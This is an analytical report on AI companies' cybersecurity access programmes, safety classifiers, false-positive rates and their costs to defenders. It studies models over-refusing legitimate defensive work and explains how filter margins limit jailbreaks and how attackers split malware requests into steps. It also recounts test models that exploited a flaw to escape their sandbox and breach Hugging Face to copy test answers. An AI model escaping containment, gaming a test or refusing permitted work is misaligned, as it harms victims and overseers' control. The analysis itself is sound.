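Each requirement addresses a risk, and an applicant who can't meet it may be able to reduce that risk in another way. The companies explain only a few of their requirements, so most of the risks in this table are inferred from what each requirement would prevent.

| Requirement | Risk it addresses | Honest applicants it screens out | Possible alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
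| Photo ID and selfie | False names, banned users who return | People without an accepted document or whom the software misreads | Video call with a reviewer, vouching by a response team |
| Minimum age of 18 | Agreements that may not bind a minor | Young maintainers | Parent's consent and an adult sponsor from the project |
| Paid plan | Disposable accounts | Volunteers | Free credits for people with a long commit history |
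| Hardware key | Account theft | People who can't afford or import one | A key supplied by the company |
| A year's registration | Shell companies created to apply | New firms | Founders' earlier work, confirmed by past clients |
| Certificates | Applicants who only pose as testers | Self-taught testers | A bug bounty platform's record |
| CVE credit or accreditation | Firms with no real testing work | Firms whose findings are confidential | Private confirmation from the companies they helped |
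| Background checks, company devices | Misuse by staff, theft | Very small firms | References and one computer used only for this work |
| Data retention | Misuse that nobody detects | Testers who owe clients confidentiality | Logs stored under the applicant's control |
| Country and type of customer | Diversion, compelled access | Honest firms in the wrong place or market | Narrower access with closer monitoring |

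Anthropic plans to let eligible organisations keep their data in cloud storage they control, as an alternative to data retention, once a system called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards is generally available. Until then, the exemption from retention is open only to organisations that already have one for the Fable or Mythos models, so a new testing firm with strict confidentiality agreements may have to choose between joining the programme and keeping its clients.

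A maintainer's commit history, the dated public record of every change he has made to a project, could replace much of the evidence about his work. It is free to inspect and takes years to build. A reviewer can confirm that the account is his by asking him to publish a random code from it. But patient attackers can build a history too. In 2024 a Microsoft engineer discovered a backdoor in XZ Utils, a compression tool included in many Linux systems. A contributor using the name Jia Tan had spent more than two years earning trust on the project before adding it. A commit history is good evidence of skill and useful work, but weaker evidence of who someone is. An attacker that patient could probably also set up a company and wait a year for Red Team Access.

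Bug bounty platforms, which pass researchers' reports to companies and handle the rewards, could help the hunter with no published flaw. A platform has records of how many of her reports were valid and whether she broke any programme's rules. With her permission, it could confirm to the AI company that she had sent, say, ten valid reports in two years with no violations, without revealing the flaws. Anthropic already accepts links to public bounty profiles as supporting evidence, but a public profile may leave out confidential work. Relying on this proof would still exclude beginners and give the platforms some power over who gets access to AI models.

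Vouching could help people who have few documents or little public record. A national incident response team may know a local researcher who has reported flaws to it for years, and a professional body can confirm that a member is in good standing. Anthropic accepts a form of vouching for firms by counting FIRST membership as proof. Extending it to individuals would favour people with good contacts, and an organisation might refuse to vouch for anyone in case it was blamed for what they did later. The AI company could reduce this fear of blame by treating the organisation's statement as evidence about past work rather than a promise about future conduct.

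Cheaper proof changes the company's decision only if it also lowers the company's estimate of the risk. Suppose a bounty platform's record cut the cost of checking the independent researcher in the earlier example from $150 a year to $10. At her estimated risk of 1 in 10,000, the expected loss would still be $500, more than the $400 she brings in, so the company would still refuse her. If the record also lowered the estimate to 1 in 15,000, the expected loss would fall to about $333 and the total cost to $343, so the company could accept her. With the lower risk but the old checking cost, the total would be $483, and the company would refuse her.

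For penetration testing, the system's owner could provide the most direct evidence. Anthropic already requires in-house red teams to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. It could accept a similar confirmation from the hospital for its eight-month-old testing firm, limited to the hospital's own systems and the dates of the test. Because a letter would be easy to forge, a reviewer would call the hospital on a number found independently. The confirmation would show that the testers have permission to attack the system, which a year's registration can't show. It would not show that they are competent or that their laptops are secure, so the firm would still need the other controls.

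## Setting automated blocks and measuring their errors

A classifier may still screen requests from defenders who pass the entry checks, and a stricter one screens requests from those who fail. The AI company has to decide how suspicious a request must look before the system blocks it. Any threshold will block some honest requests, let some attacks through, or both.

### How a threshold works

A classifier gives each request a score, and the system blocks those that score above a chosen threshold. Suppose scores run from 0 to 100. An attacker who disguises his purpose well scores 45, a programmer looking for flaws in her own code scores 50, and an analyst who pastes in ransomware to learn how to detect it scores 85. A threshold of 40 blocks all three, and a threshold of 90 blocks none. Any threshold low enough to block the attacker also blocks the two defenders, because they score higher.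 To do better, the company needs a better classifier or information from outside the request, such as who is asking.

Anthropic sets its blocking threshold to include a "safety margin", a range of probably harmless requests that it blocks on purpose. According to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the margin limits the damage from jailbreaks because a user who gets slightly past the filter usually reaches only the requests in the margin, not the dangerous ones.

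That protection causes problems for honest users, as they found after the US government's June order. The jailbreak that prompted the order came from Amazon researchers, and Anthropic described what it unlocked as routine defensive work. The company still trained a new classifier that blocked the technique more than 99% of the time, and conceded that the classifier would flag more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic had a strong reason to accept those extra errors because its two best models were offline.

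A company can set a threshold without knowing how common attacks are. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) describes a method that uses only the scores of harmless traffic. The company picks the share of harmless requests it is willing to flag, say 2%, and sets the threshold to match. Many classifiers produce only a fixed set of scores, so an exact match isn't always possible. If 3% of harmless requests get the highest possible score, any threshold that flags anything will flag at least that 3%, and the company cannot get down to 2% without changing the classifier.

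A threshold that works on one set of requests may fail on another. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) tested detectors that look for signs of risk in a model's internal activity. With thresholds carried over from other data, the main detectors blocked most of the harmless requests that the researchers had matched to harmful ones. Other classifiers blocked fewer harmless requests but missed many harmful ones. At a fixed reference setting, the detectors still blocked 9 to 18 of 70 harmless requests. The requests were deliberately difficult, so these figures do not predict error rates in normal traffic. The results are relevant because OpenAI added detectors of this general type to its filters with GPT-5.6, though it uses them alongside other safeguards.

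### What a block looks like to the user

Blocks take several forms, and some are easy to miss when counting errors. When a model refuses because of its training, the refusal looks like an ordinary answer. When OpenAI's filter blocks a request, it returns an error code to the customer's software, sometimes partway through an answer. OpenAI applies these filter blocks to individual requests from customers whose data it does not retain, in addition to the limits it sets on accounts. A testing firm that avoids data retention to protect its clients may therefore see more interruptions.

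Users may not notice when they are diverted to a weaker model. In *Ask HN* (2026), a user of OpenAI's coding tool Codex wrote that it suddenly slowed down one afternoon in February. He turned on the logs and found that GPT-5.2 was answering instead of GPT-5.3-Codex. According to a message quoted in a user discussion, *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, OpenAI planned to add notices. *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that the tool displayed one by the end of April. Complaints made before the notices appeared probably understate how often diversion happened, because users cannot complain about a diversion they don't know about.

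A diverted user gets an answer, but it may be much worse. When Fable 5's filter catches a security request, Opus 4.8 answers it instead, and Anthropic found that Opus 4.8 was substantially behind Mythos Preview on security work. A company that counts only refusals would record these diversions as successes.

Repeated flags can also affect the whole account. Vaughan reports that OpenAI could divert all of a user's requests until the user verified their identity or the restriction lapsed. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), GPT-6 Astra also refuses a wider range of security requests from accounts that OpenAI considers higher risk.

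Rules based on the number of flags penalise people who do a lot of security work. Suppose a filter wrongly flags 2% of good requests and the company suspends any account with five flags in a week. A researcher who sends 500 good requests that week can expect ten false flags and has about a 97% chance of suspension if the errors are independent. Someone who sends 20 has almost no chance of suspension. Some border banks made a similar mistake when they closed accounts after a set number of suspicious activity reports. Counting flags as a share of requests would be fairer to the researcher, but an attacker could then hide by sending hundreds of harmless requests.

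### Why a harmless follow-up can trigger a block

Each time a user sends a message, the model also receives the earlier conversation, and the filter checks all the text. Suppose an analyst pastes in malware, gets an explanation, and then asks the model to put the main points in a table for her manager. The new request is harmless, but the malware is still in the conversation and can raise the filter's score above the threshold.

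Anthropic warns that a user who switches back to Fable 5 after a diversion may trigger the filter again while the original request is still in the conversation. Editing the earlier message often helps. In April 2026, PiunikaWeb reported that researchers using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, had to restart sessions because of this. Tim Becker had several exploit-development sessions under way and got the same error each time he tried to resume one. Coding tools are especially prone to the problem because they open files on their own. At least one user reported that Claude Code's agents failed when they came across security-related material in a codebase.

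The companies have good reason to check the whole conversation, because a filter that ignored earlier text would be easy to evade. An attacker can build malware in small steps and finish with "now make it run faster", a request that is dangerous only because of what came before. OpenAI has gone further with Astra by improving its safeguards' ability to connect separate conversations. However, when a filter takes earlier text into account, a single mistake can lead to a dozen blocks.

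### The base-rate problem

If malicious requests are rare, even an accurate filter will block more legitimate requests than malicious ones. Suppose, hypothetically, that 1,000 of 1,000,000 security requests (0.1%) are malicious, and that a filter catches 95% of these but wrongly flags 2% of the rest. It blocks 950 malicious requests and misses 50, but it also blocks 19,980 legitimate ones. Only about 4.5% of its 20,930 blocks are correct.

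A flag multiplies the odds that a request is malicious by 47.5 (95% divided by 2%), but those odds started at 1 to 999, so they rise only to about 1 to 21. For half of its blocks to be correct, the filter would have to wrongly flag fewer than one legitimate request in a thousand while still catching 95% of malicious requests.

If half the requests in a test set are malicious, 98% of the same filter's blocks will be correct. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* warns that test sets contain far more misuse than real traffic does, so high precision (the share of flags that are correct) in a test is little guide to how a filter will perform in use.

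The company may well be right to keep the filter on if most of the 19,980 interruptions delay users by only a few seconds and some of the 950 blocked attacks would have shut down a hospital. Bank alerts had a similar record, with about 4% leading to a report. But bank staff could review an alert before the customer noticed anything, whereas an AI filter usually blocks a request before anyone reviews it.

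A researcher's chance of being falsely blocked at least once grows with the number of requests she sends. If each legitimate request has a 2% chance of a false block and the errors are independent, a researcher who sends 50 of them has a 64% chance of at least one false block (1 − 0.98^50).

Real errors are not independent, because the same file or type of work keeps triggering the filter. In the most extreme case, the filter would block every request from one honest researcher in 50 and none from the other 49. The overall error rate would still be 2%, but the filter would wrongly exclude a few people instead of slightly inconveniencing many. A company that publishes only its average error rate cannot show which of these is happening.

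### What approval changes

Identity checks help if attackers are rarer among the users who pass them. Suppose approved users send 100,000 requests and only 0.01% of them are malicious. The table compares the original filter with a looser one that catches 60% of malicious requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of good ones.

| | All users, original filter | Approved users, original filter | Approved users, looser filter |
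|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Malicious requests | 1,000 | 10 | 10 |
| Malicious requests blocked | 950 | 9.5 | 6 |
| Good requests blocked | 19,980 | 2,000 | 100 |
| Share of blocks that are correct | 4.5% | 0.5% | 5.7% |
| Chance of a false block in 50 good requests | 64% | 64% | 5% |

Approving researchers doesn't reduce how often the filter wrongly blocks them unless the company also loosens the filter. With the original setting, only about one in 200 blocks among approved users is correct. On average, loosening the filter prevents 1,900 false blocks and lets through 3.5 more malicious requests. This is worthwhile if missing one malicious request does less harm than about 540 false blocks, which is probably true for log analysis but may not be for an attack on a power grid.

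Using a looser filter for approved users becomes a worse trade-off if attackers can buy or steal approved accounts. If 0.1% of requests from approved users were malicious, as in the general population, the looser filter would miss 35 more malicious requests and prevent only about 54 false blocks for each additional miss. A programme that protects its accounts better can therefore use looser filters.

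Defenders without approval gain almost nothing from any of this. After the approved users' requests are removed from the original million, 0.11% of the rest are malicious, so the original filter is still the sensible choice for everyone else. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* says the company also considers "account trust signals" when it refines its safeguards. These could help an honest user who never applied, but the company does not name them, so she cannot know how to earn that trust.

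The share of attackers also varies by task. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* uses five properties to assess a request: how often legitimate users are expected to make it, its contribution to an attack, the harm that could follow, the benefit to defenders, and the technical difficulty. A company could use this approach to set a high blocking threshold for reading security logs and a low one for disguising malware.

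### What happened in a student defence competition

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of how models treat defenders. It analysed 2,390 prompts from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams protect live systems from professional attackers. All the prompts came from authorised defenders. The researchers, who work at the AI data and testing company Scale AI, compared three models and counted outright refusals, deflections such as advice to consult a professional, and answers too vague to use. Together these made up 291 responses, or 12.2%.

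| Group of prompts | Share refused |
|---|---|
| Sent to Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 19.5% |
| Sent to GPT-4o | 10.2% |
| Sent to Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model | 6.6% |
| System hardening (making a system's settings more secure) | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |
| With attack-related words | 30.5% |
| Without attack-related words | 11.2% |
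| With a statement of authorisation | 21.8% |
| Without a statement of authorisation | 11.6% |

The models were 2.72 times as likely to refuse prompts that contained one of the attack-related words, which included "exploit", "payload" and "shell". The researchers also trained a program to predict refusals and scored it on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.572 when it used only the attack-related words and statements of authorisation, and 0.827 when it used a numerical representation of the prompt's overall meaning. The models were also more likely to refuse prompts that were similar in meaning to a refused prompt. This suggests that they refused requests that resembled attacks, whatever words the students used.

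Students who mentioned their authorisation, for instance by writing that they were on the blue (defending) team, got more refusals. Campbell and colleagues suggest that such a statement may draw attention to how sensitive the request is, or may resemble the false claims attackers make in jailbreaks. When they rewrote prompts to remove the statements, the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%.

That test is weaker than it looks. In the paper's one full example, a student wanted a tool that would try default passwords on every web application on a network, to train a competition team. The rewritten prompt removed the reference to a try-out but also changed the stated purpose. The researchers also describe rewriting prompts that the models had refused. Because a model's answers vary, some of those prompts might have succeeded unchanged on a second attempt, and resending them would have shown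 how many.

The study also reports that the highest refusal rate in the data, 50.0%, was for prompts with both attack-related words and a statement of authorisation. The published percentages imply that this group contained only about ten prompts, so one or two different answers would have changed the rate substantially.

Automatic labelling adds further uncertainty. The researchers used lists of phrases to identify refusals and sort the prompts by task. A question about securing a server after a ransomware attack would count as malware analysis, because "ransomware" is on the first list that the program checks. Three of the researchers labelled 200 responses by hand and classed 35% as refusals, while the program classed 50% that way. The researchers therefore treat their refusal rates as upper bounds. The sample had a far higher refusal rate than the full set, so its error rate cannot be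 used to correct the 12.2%.

The results also describe the trained refusals of models from 2024, not separate filters like Fable 5's. Some of those refusals would be deliberate today. Anthropic counts trying passwords across many accounts as high-risk dual use, so under its current rules the student with the password tool would need approval. The study is good evidence that models can refuse legitimate defensive work because it resembles an attack, but it cannot provide a current error rate.

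Anyone can tell a model that they have permission, so the claim is weak evidence that they do. A company that has checked a user's identity should attach the approval to the account, where the user can't forge it, and make sure that both the filter and the model use it.

### OpenAI's August test

In OpenAI's August 2026 test of advanced requests, standard GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them, Sol with Daybreak Blue completed 2.0%, and GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%. GPT-5.5-Cyber, the earlier specialist model, completed 57.3%.

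Because Blue removed the filters around Sol, nearly all the refusals that Blue members still met came from the model's training, which an identity check does not change. OpenAI said that researchers who used GPT-5.5-Cyber before August had told it about persistent refusals. They had reason to complain, since that model failed to complete more than two in five of the test requests.

Although Sol complied with only 1.5% of the requests, some of its refusals may have been correct. One of OpenAI's sample requests asks for a tool that bypasses Keychain, Apple's password store, and decrypts the cookies in a Chrome browser. A tester may need this, but a thief could use it to take over someone's accounts. Only GPT-5.6-Cyber complied. The test measures how permissive each model is, but not how well it distinguishes good requests from bad, because it lacks a matching set of requests that even approved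 users should not get help with.

Blue members could also get more from Sol than its 2.0% response rate on OpenAI's advanced requests suggests. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a known flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine into a full exploit, Sol with Blue could write exploits, and it beat GPT-5.6-Cyber under the standard limit on the number of steps. The wording and setting of a task probably affect whether Sol refuses, so a single response rate is a poor guide to how it will respond in anyone's actual work.

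The August figures do not apply to GPT-6. When OpenAI announced Astra on 1 September, it expected the safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately wanted. It first opened advanced security work to a small group of testers and promised to expand access through Blue later. Blue had lifted the standard safeguards on Sol in August, but by early December it still did not lift them on the newest general model, GPT-6.2 Astra.

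Astra has a separate monitor that checks whether the model itself is exceeding its instructions. If the monitor pauses a task in ChatGPT or Codex, the user may be able to review the action and continue, but a task running through the API stops. OpenAI warns that its checks may interrupt long-running tasks, as well as work that has no obvious link to security. A researcher who leaves an agent testing software overnight could find it stopped the next morning, even if no one suspected her of misuse.

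### Complaints about Fable 5 and other models

Researchers had complained about automated blocks for months before the August test. In April, Helton asked Claude Code to look for interesting patterns in the new settings for Git hooks, scripts that run automatically when a programmer saves or shares code. The filter blocked the request as "violative cyber content", which led him to apply for verification.

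The complaints increased in June, when Anthropic released Fable 5 and began diverting security requests to Opus 4.8. Valentina Palmiotti, a researcher at IBM X-Force, said that Fable rejected anything even indirectly related to security, including requests to read a blog post (Сизов, 2026, *Дослідники з кібербезпеки незадоволені обмеженнями у Fable від Anthropic*, in Ukrainian). Matt Suiche, another veteran researcher, complained that a request for secure code could be diverted, and thought the filter was responding to keywords.

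One small test counts against the keyword theory. In *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, an anonymous tester, seconds0, gave 120 multiple-choice exam questions to Fable 5. Its filters blocked 43 of them, including all 15 on high-school biology, but none of the 15 on computer security. Opus 4.8 answered all 120. A filter that reacted to security vocabulary alone would probably have blocked some of the security questions. But exam questions are not much like a researcher's work, and only 15 were on security. Even if the filters wrongly blocked 18% of such questions, they would block none in a set of 15 about one time in 20.

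Anthropic product manager Dianne Penn told Axios that the company was being deliberately conservative with its filters at launch and that some legitimate security work might go to another model. Anthropic said at the time that it had accepted this so that it could release the model both safely and quickly, and it promised to reduce false positives later. This is a reasonable defence of a temporary setting, but it becomes weaker the longer the setting lasts. The classifier that Anthropic added three weeks after launch made the filter stricter.

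OpenAI's users had similar problems. *The Guardian False-Positive Crisis* (Vaughan, 2026) describes complaints between May and July from security professionals, engineers and game designers whose Codex sessions had stopped. After an update on 9 July, the tool misclassified ordinary uploads of code to private repositories as data theft. A single update can therefore change the error rate, and earlier measurements may no longer apply.

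These complaints are good evidence of what kinds of mistakes the filters make, but not of how often they make them. Users whose work goes smoothly rarely post about it, and nobody knows how many requests the complainants sent. Some complainants were also objecting to deliberate policy. Anthropic deliberately restricts exploit development like Becker's, but it intends to allow requests for secure code like those Suiche described.

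### What the published error rates measure

That difference affects how a company counts its errors. Anthropic describes blocks on plainly benign work as likely false positives, but it intends to block exploit development by unapproved users, including legitimate testers. Suppose that 15,000 of the 19,980 good requests blocked in the earlier example were for authorised exploit work. The company could call those blocks correct and report a false-positive rate of 0.5%, while defenders would still count 2%. The rate is useful only if the company says whether it counts mistakes in applying the policy or all legitimate work that the policy blocks.

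The best-known figure from 2026 is Anthropic's statement at launch that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. As The Hacker News (2026) pointed out, this counts every diversion, including correct ones, so it is a ceiling on the disruption and not a false-positive rate. It also averages over all users, most of whom never ask about security. CovertSwarm, a security-testing firm, wrote in *Claude Fable 5* that for people who do security work, "that 5% is the job". If 3% of sessions involved security work and the filter interrupted every one of them, the total could still be below 5%.

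Under its billing rules, Anthropic charges for some requests that it blocks before giving any answer, but only in biology, distillation (copying a model's abilities to train another) and the development of advanced AI models. It explains that its false-positive rates were lowest in these areas as of September 2026. The false-positive rate for security was therefore presumably higher, though Anthropic does not give the number.

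System cards, the safety reports companies publish with new models, describe more careful tests, but these often cover only part of the system. In its card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reported that the model refused malicious security requests in Claude Code much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refused more legitimate ones. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra handled harmful requests more safely than earlier models while refusing fewer harmless ones. OpenAI ran those tests without the outer filters, so the results do not show how often users of the finished product are blocked.

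The filters seem to be improving. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests, and that Anthropic considers the model's safeguards as strong as its predecessor's. If the filter in the invented example also blocked 55% fewer requests and still caught 950 attacks, total blocks would fall from 20,930 to about 9,420. It would block more than 11,000 fewer honest requests, but about nine in ten of the remaining blocks would still be mistakes.

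## What blocked access costs defenders

A block on legitimate work usually delays someone by a few minutes. In July 2026, however, automated blocks stopped the security team at Hugging Face, a platform where people publish AI models and datasets, from using leading AI models to investigate an attack on the company.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an attack that an AI agent carried out entirely, in many thousands of small steps. A malicious dataset exploited two weaknesses in Hugging Face's automatic dataset processing to run its own code on a server. The agent then took over the machine, stole credentials (passwords and digital keys) and spread to several other groups of servers over a weekend.

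Hugging Face's monitoring system, which also uses AI, detected the attack. The team fixed the weaknesses, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. The intruder had reached some internal datasets, but the team found no sign that it had altered any public model.

To work out what the agent had done, the team wanted AI models to read a log of more than 17,000 of its actions. The models would build a timeline, list the credentials the agent had touched and separate real damage from decoys. The team first tried leading commercial models, but the providers' filters blocked the requests because the log contained real attack commands and exploit code.

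Anthropic's rules allow users to read security logs, and models refused none of the log-analysis prompts in the student competition described earlier. But attack code in a log can trigger a filter that checks all of a model's input.

The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own servers. Hugging Face reported that the AI analysis took hours instead of the usual days. Running the model in-house also kept the attacker's data and the stolen credentials inside the company.

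At that point Hugging Face did not know who was behind the attack. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the agent had come from its own testing. The company had been running GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model on ExploitGym, a test of how well models exploit software flaws. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI had reduced their refusals and turned off the filters it uses on its public products.

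The test environment had no direct internet access, but the models could install software through a program called Artifactory. They found an unknown flaw in Artifactory and used it to get online, then broke into Hugging Face to copy the test answers from its database. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the research model was mainly responsible for the intrusion.

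OpenAI has since added Hugging Face to its access programme, but the team had already begun its analysis with open models when OpenAI contacted it.

### How much the block cost Hugging Face

The case is good evidence that filters can block urgent, authorised work at a large, well-known company. It also shows why defenders need approval before an emergency. Anthropic now aims to review Defense Access applications in two days, but this intruder spread through Hugging Face's servers in a weekend.

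The harm from the block is much less clear. The comparison of hours with days is between AI and manual work, and Hugging Face got that saving from GLM-5.2. The company did not report how long it spent on blocked requests, which models it had tried, or whether those models would have found anything that GLM-5.2 missed. If GLM-5.2 was nearly as good as the blocked models, the company lost only the time it took to switch.

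Hugging Face also has a commercial interest in open models. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, has opposed US restrictions on them, according to Forlini (2026) in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*. He told Forlini that defenders can't have their tools refuse to examine malicious code or their accounts flagged in the middle of an incident. OpenAI's account confirms that the team was using open models but does not mention the blocked requests.

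David Sacks, the Trump administration's former AI and crypto czar, took the case as proof that there was "no reason to limit American models" on tasks that Chinese models perform. His argument is strong for reading logs but much weaker for carrying out attacks, because the models that broke into Hugging Face were running without their usual filters. Hugging Face wrote that its experience was not an argument against safeguards on commercial models.

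AI companies have reason to be careful even with requests that look defensive. teiss reported that attackers in recent breaches had tricked models into treating their requests as legitimate defence. An attacker could submit a log from his own failed intrusion and ask how the victim had noticed him. The log alone might not be enough to distinguish him from the victim's security team, but a verified account would help.

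### Defenders who switched to open models

Other defenders have switched too. In *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security*, Andrew Ng (2026), a co-founder of the education company Coursera, describes asking Claude Code with Fable 5 and OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol to review the security of OpenWorker, his open-source AI agent. Codex mapped out possible attacks and then refused to continue, while Claude Code tried to use a weaker model. His team finished the review by running OpenWorker itself with two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. Ng campaigns for open models, and his account also promotes his own product.

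Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge professor who helps maintain the programming language OCaml, wanted to show how little information an AI agent needs to find a new flaw. Fable refused the task, so he used the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro instead (Willison, 2026, *Just a rumour of a bug is enough*). Anthropic may have intended the refusal, since it reserves exploit work for approved organisations.

TechTarget's *Security vendors turn to multi-model, open AI to bypass guardrails* (2026) reported that refusals were also pushing security companies to build products around several models and to run open-weight models themselves. Many signatories of the June expert letter were already using open models.

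These accounts show that some defenders switch after a block, but not how many. People who gave up are less likely to write about it, and a company with customers has more reason to find a replacement than a volunteer does. Some of this work continues where the original provider can't see it, just as remittances moved to cash after banks closed accounts.

Others stay with the commercial model and put up with the blocks. In techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), a product engineer describes asking Claude Code to look for easy security improvements in his own product. It found a flaw that needed a one-line fix, and then the safeguards stopped the work. He objected to having to show ID, wait several business days and give up any exemption from data retention to protect his own service. Anthropic intends to let people fix known flaws, so this block was probably a false positive even under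 its own policy.

### How far open models trail

How much a blocked defender loses depends partly on the quality of substitutes such as open-weight models. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which matched each open model with closed models that performed about as well and measured the time between their releases. The estimated gap was 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

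The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks that test separate skills, such as exploiting a website or taking a program apart. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well on these as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both released in February. The higher figure comes from simulated attacks on whole networks. In one 32-step attack, which AISI estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, released the previous November.

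AISI considered the network results weaker evidence because it had fewer of these tests. It also warned that open models might not repeat the unusually large improvements that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. A gap measured in months can therefore hide a large difference in ability. A defender with GLM-5.2 in June had roughly the abilities of a leading February model, while Anthropic's partners had been using Mythos Preview since April.

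The difference may be smaller for investigation. Two security companies, Graphistry and Semgrep, found that GLM-5.2 matched leading American models at investigating incidents and finding flaws, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*. This suggests Hugging Face lost little quality by switching. A penetration tester who needs a model to carry an attack through many steps would probably lose more.

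The gap then narrowed. On 14 August Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 but gave access only to selected security partners. Axios reported in *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* that Z.ai delayed releasing the weights for two weeks to strengthen the model's safeguards. The weights have been public since 28 August (Cornelißen, 2026, *GLM-5.3*).

In Z.ai's own tests, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, which measures how well models find known flaws. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, both released in June, scored 83.8% and 83.6%. GLM-5.3 was still behind both at turning flaws into working exploits. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models, so these scores do not reflect the gap in December.

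*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* points out that Z.ai's restriction, unlike those of the American programmes, was temporary. Its partners got a two-week head start, after which neither honest researchers nor attackers needed approval. Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control what people did with the released weights. Cornelißen argues that outsiders can't judge what the delay achieved.

### Why small defenders lose more

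GLM-5.3 is free to download but expensive to run. Even the most compressed version needs 217 gigabytes of memory and gives noticeably worse answers. A better version, at 467 gigabytes, barely fits on a Mac Studio that costs a little over €10,000. Cornelißen concludes that the model suits hosting companies and firms with their own clusters of AI chips, and suggests that most teams look at a smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash.

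Cisco Talos, the threat research group of the technology company Cisco, argues that running the strongest models in-house is unrealistic for most security teams because they lack the expertise as well as the money. Hugging Face already had the servers and people who knew how to use them, but a regional hospital with two security staff probably has neither.

Small defenders can pay a hosting company to run an open model for them, which can be cheaper than using a closed one. AISI estimated that one long network test cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6. But the defender has to send the log to another company, along with any passwords or patient records in it. A tester whose contract forbids sharing a client's data may not be able to do this.

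Large firms also have more ways to avoid or reverse a block. A major customer may have an account manager who can pass a complaint to the right team, and staff who can document the firm's work for a reviewer. It probably has contracts with several AI companies, so it can try another model within minutes. A lone researcher usually has to write her own application, wait for an answer and pay for a second subscription. OpenAI gave Hugging Face access within days of the intrusion becoming public, but few small defenders could expect the same treatment, because that intrusion had involved OpenAI's own models and attracted worldwide attention.

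Delay can be especially harmful for volunteers who maintain public software. Madhavapeddy reported that automated probes for a flaw reached his website within about ten minutes after maintainers shared a security fix for discussion. Discussing and testing a fix normally takes several days. If a filter blocks a maintainer's work on the fix, attackers with unrestricted models have more time to exploit the flaw, and even a two-day review of the maintainer's application for access would come too late.

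Slow CVE assignment adds to the problem. Nick Craig-Wood, who maintains the file-copying tool rclone, said that GitHub now takes three or four weeks to assign a CVE number to a flaw, up from two or three days. A new testing firm that hopes to qualify for Red Team Access through a CVE credit may therefore have to wait longer to apply.

### Whether access helps people find more flaws

The AI companies' main evidence for their programmes is the number of flaws that approved partners have found. OpenUK, a British organisation that promotes open technology, warns that these figures are largely self-reported and not directly comparable. Anthropic estimated that its tools had found 6,202 serious flaws in more than 1,000 open-source projects. Z.ai, whose model weights anyone can download, has claimed that its GLM models found more than 2,400 flaws of all kinds.

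Neither total shows how many flaws the same people would have found with an ordinary model. Approved partners also tend to have more staff and better access to important software than everyone else. A fair test would compare similar researchers with and without access, but no such comparison appears to be public. There also seem to be no good figures on how many flaws independent researchers and small firms find compared with large firms. Without those figures, nobody can say how many flaws remain undiscovered because a programme turned someone away.

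Handling reported flaws may be more urgent than finding new ones. Craig-Wood said rclone received about 20 security reports in its first ten years and more than 40 in a single month this summer. About three quarters of the recent ones contained something worth examining, so he could not ignore them. Another report from a newly approved researcher would add to that backlog. For a project like his, a block on reviewing or writing a fix probably does more damage than a block on looking for another flaw.

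### What offsets the loss

Some people without direct access still benefit from the programmes. A hospital whose security supplier already uses Mythos may lose little when a filter blocks its own staff. Z.ai also offers free scans to open-source maintainers, who don't need their own hardware to use them. The AI companies' published figures on partners and credits don't include how many applicants were rejected or how many approved users work alone.

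The restrictions may also prevent attacks that nobody can count. OpenAI can detect and ban an attacker who uses ChatGPT, but no one can do the same to an attacker who runs GLM-5.2 on his own computer. AISI describes the months before open models catch up as time for defenders to prepare. Unapproved defenders also have to wait through those months, so they benefit only if someone else fixes the software they use.

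How much harm access restrictions prevent depends on how much attackers can do with better models. Jason Baker of the security firm GuidePoint told Axios in June that many AI-made exploits and malware found in real attacks were not very good. By November the NCSC was reporting a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks, many of them using cheap open models. Both reports make it harder to argue that filters on ordinary defensive work were preventing much harm, since attackers either lacked the skill to use AI well or had other models available. Neither shows whether the strongest models would have made those attackers much more dangerous.

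### Estimating the loss from one block

A company or a defender can estimate the cost of a wrongful block from the value of the task, the delay, the quality of the substitute and the risk of sending sensitive data elsewhere:

loss = V₀ − max(0, qV_d − k − rS)

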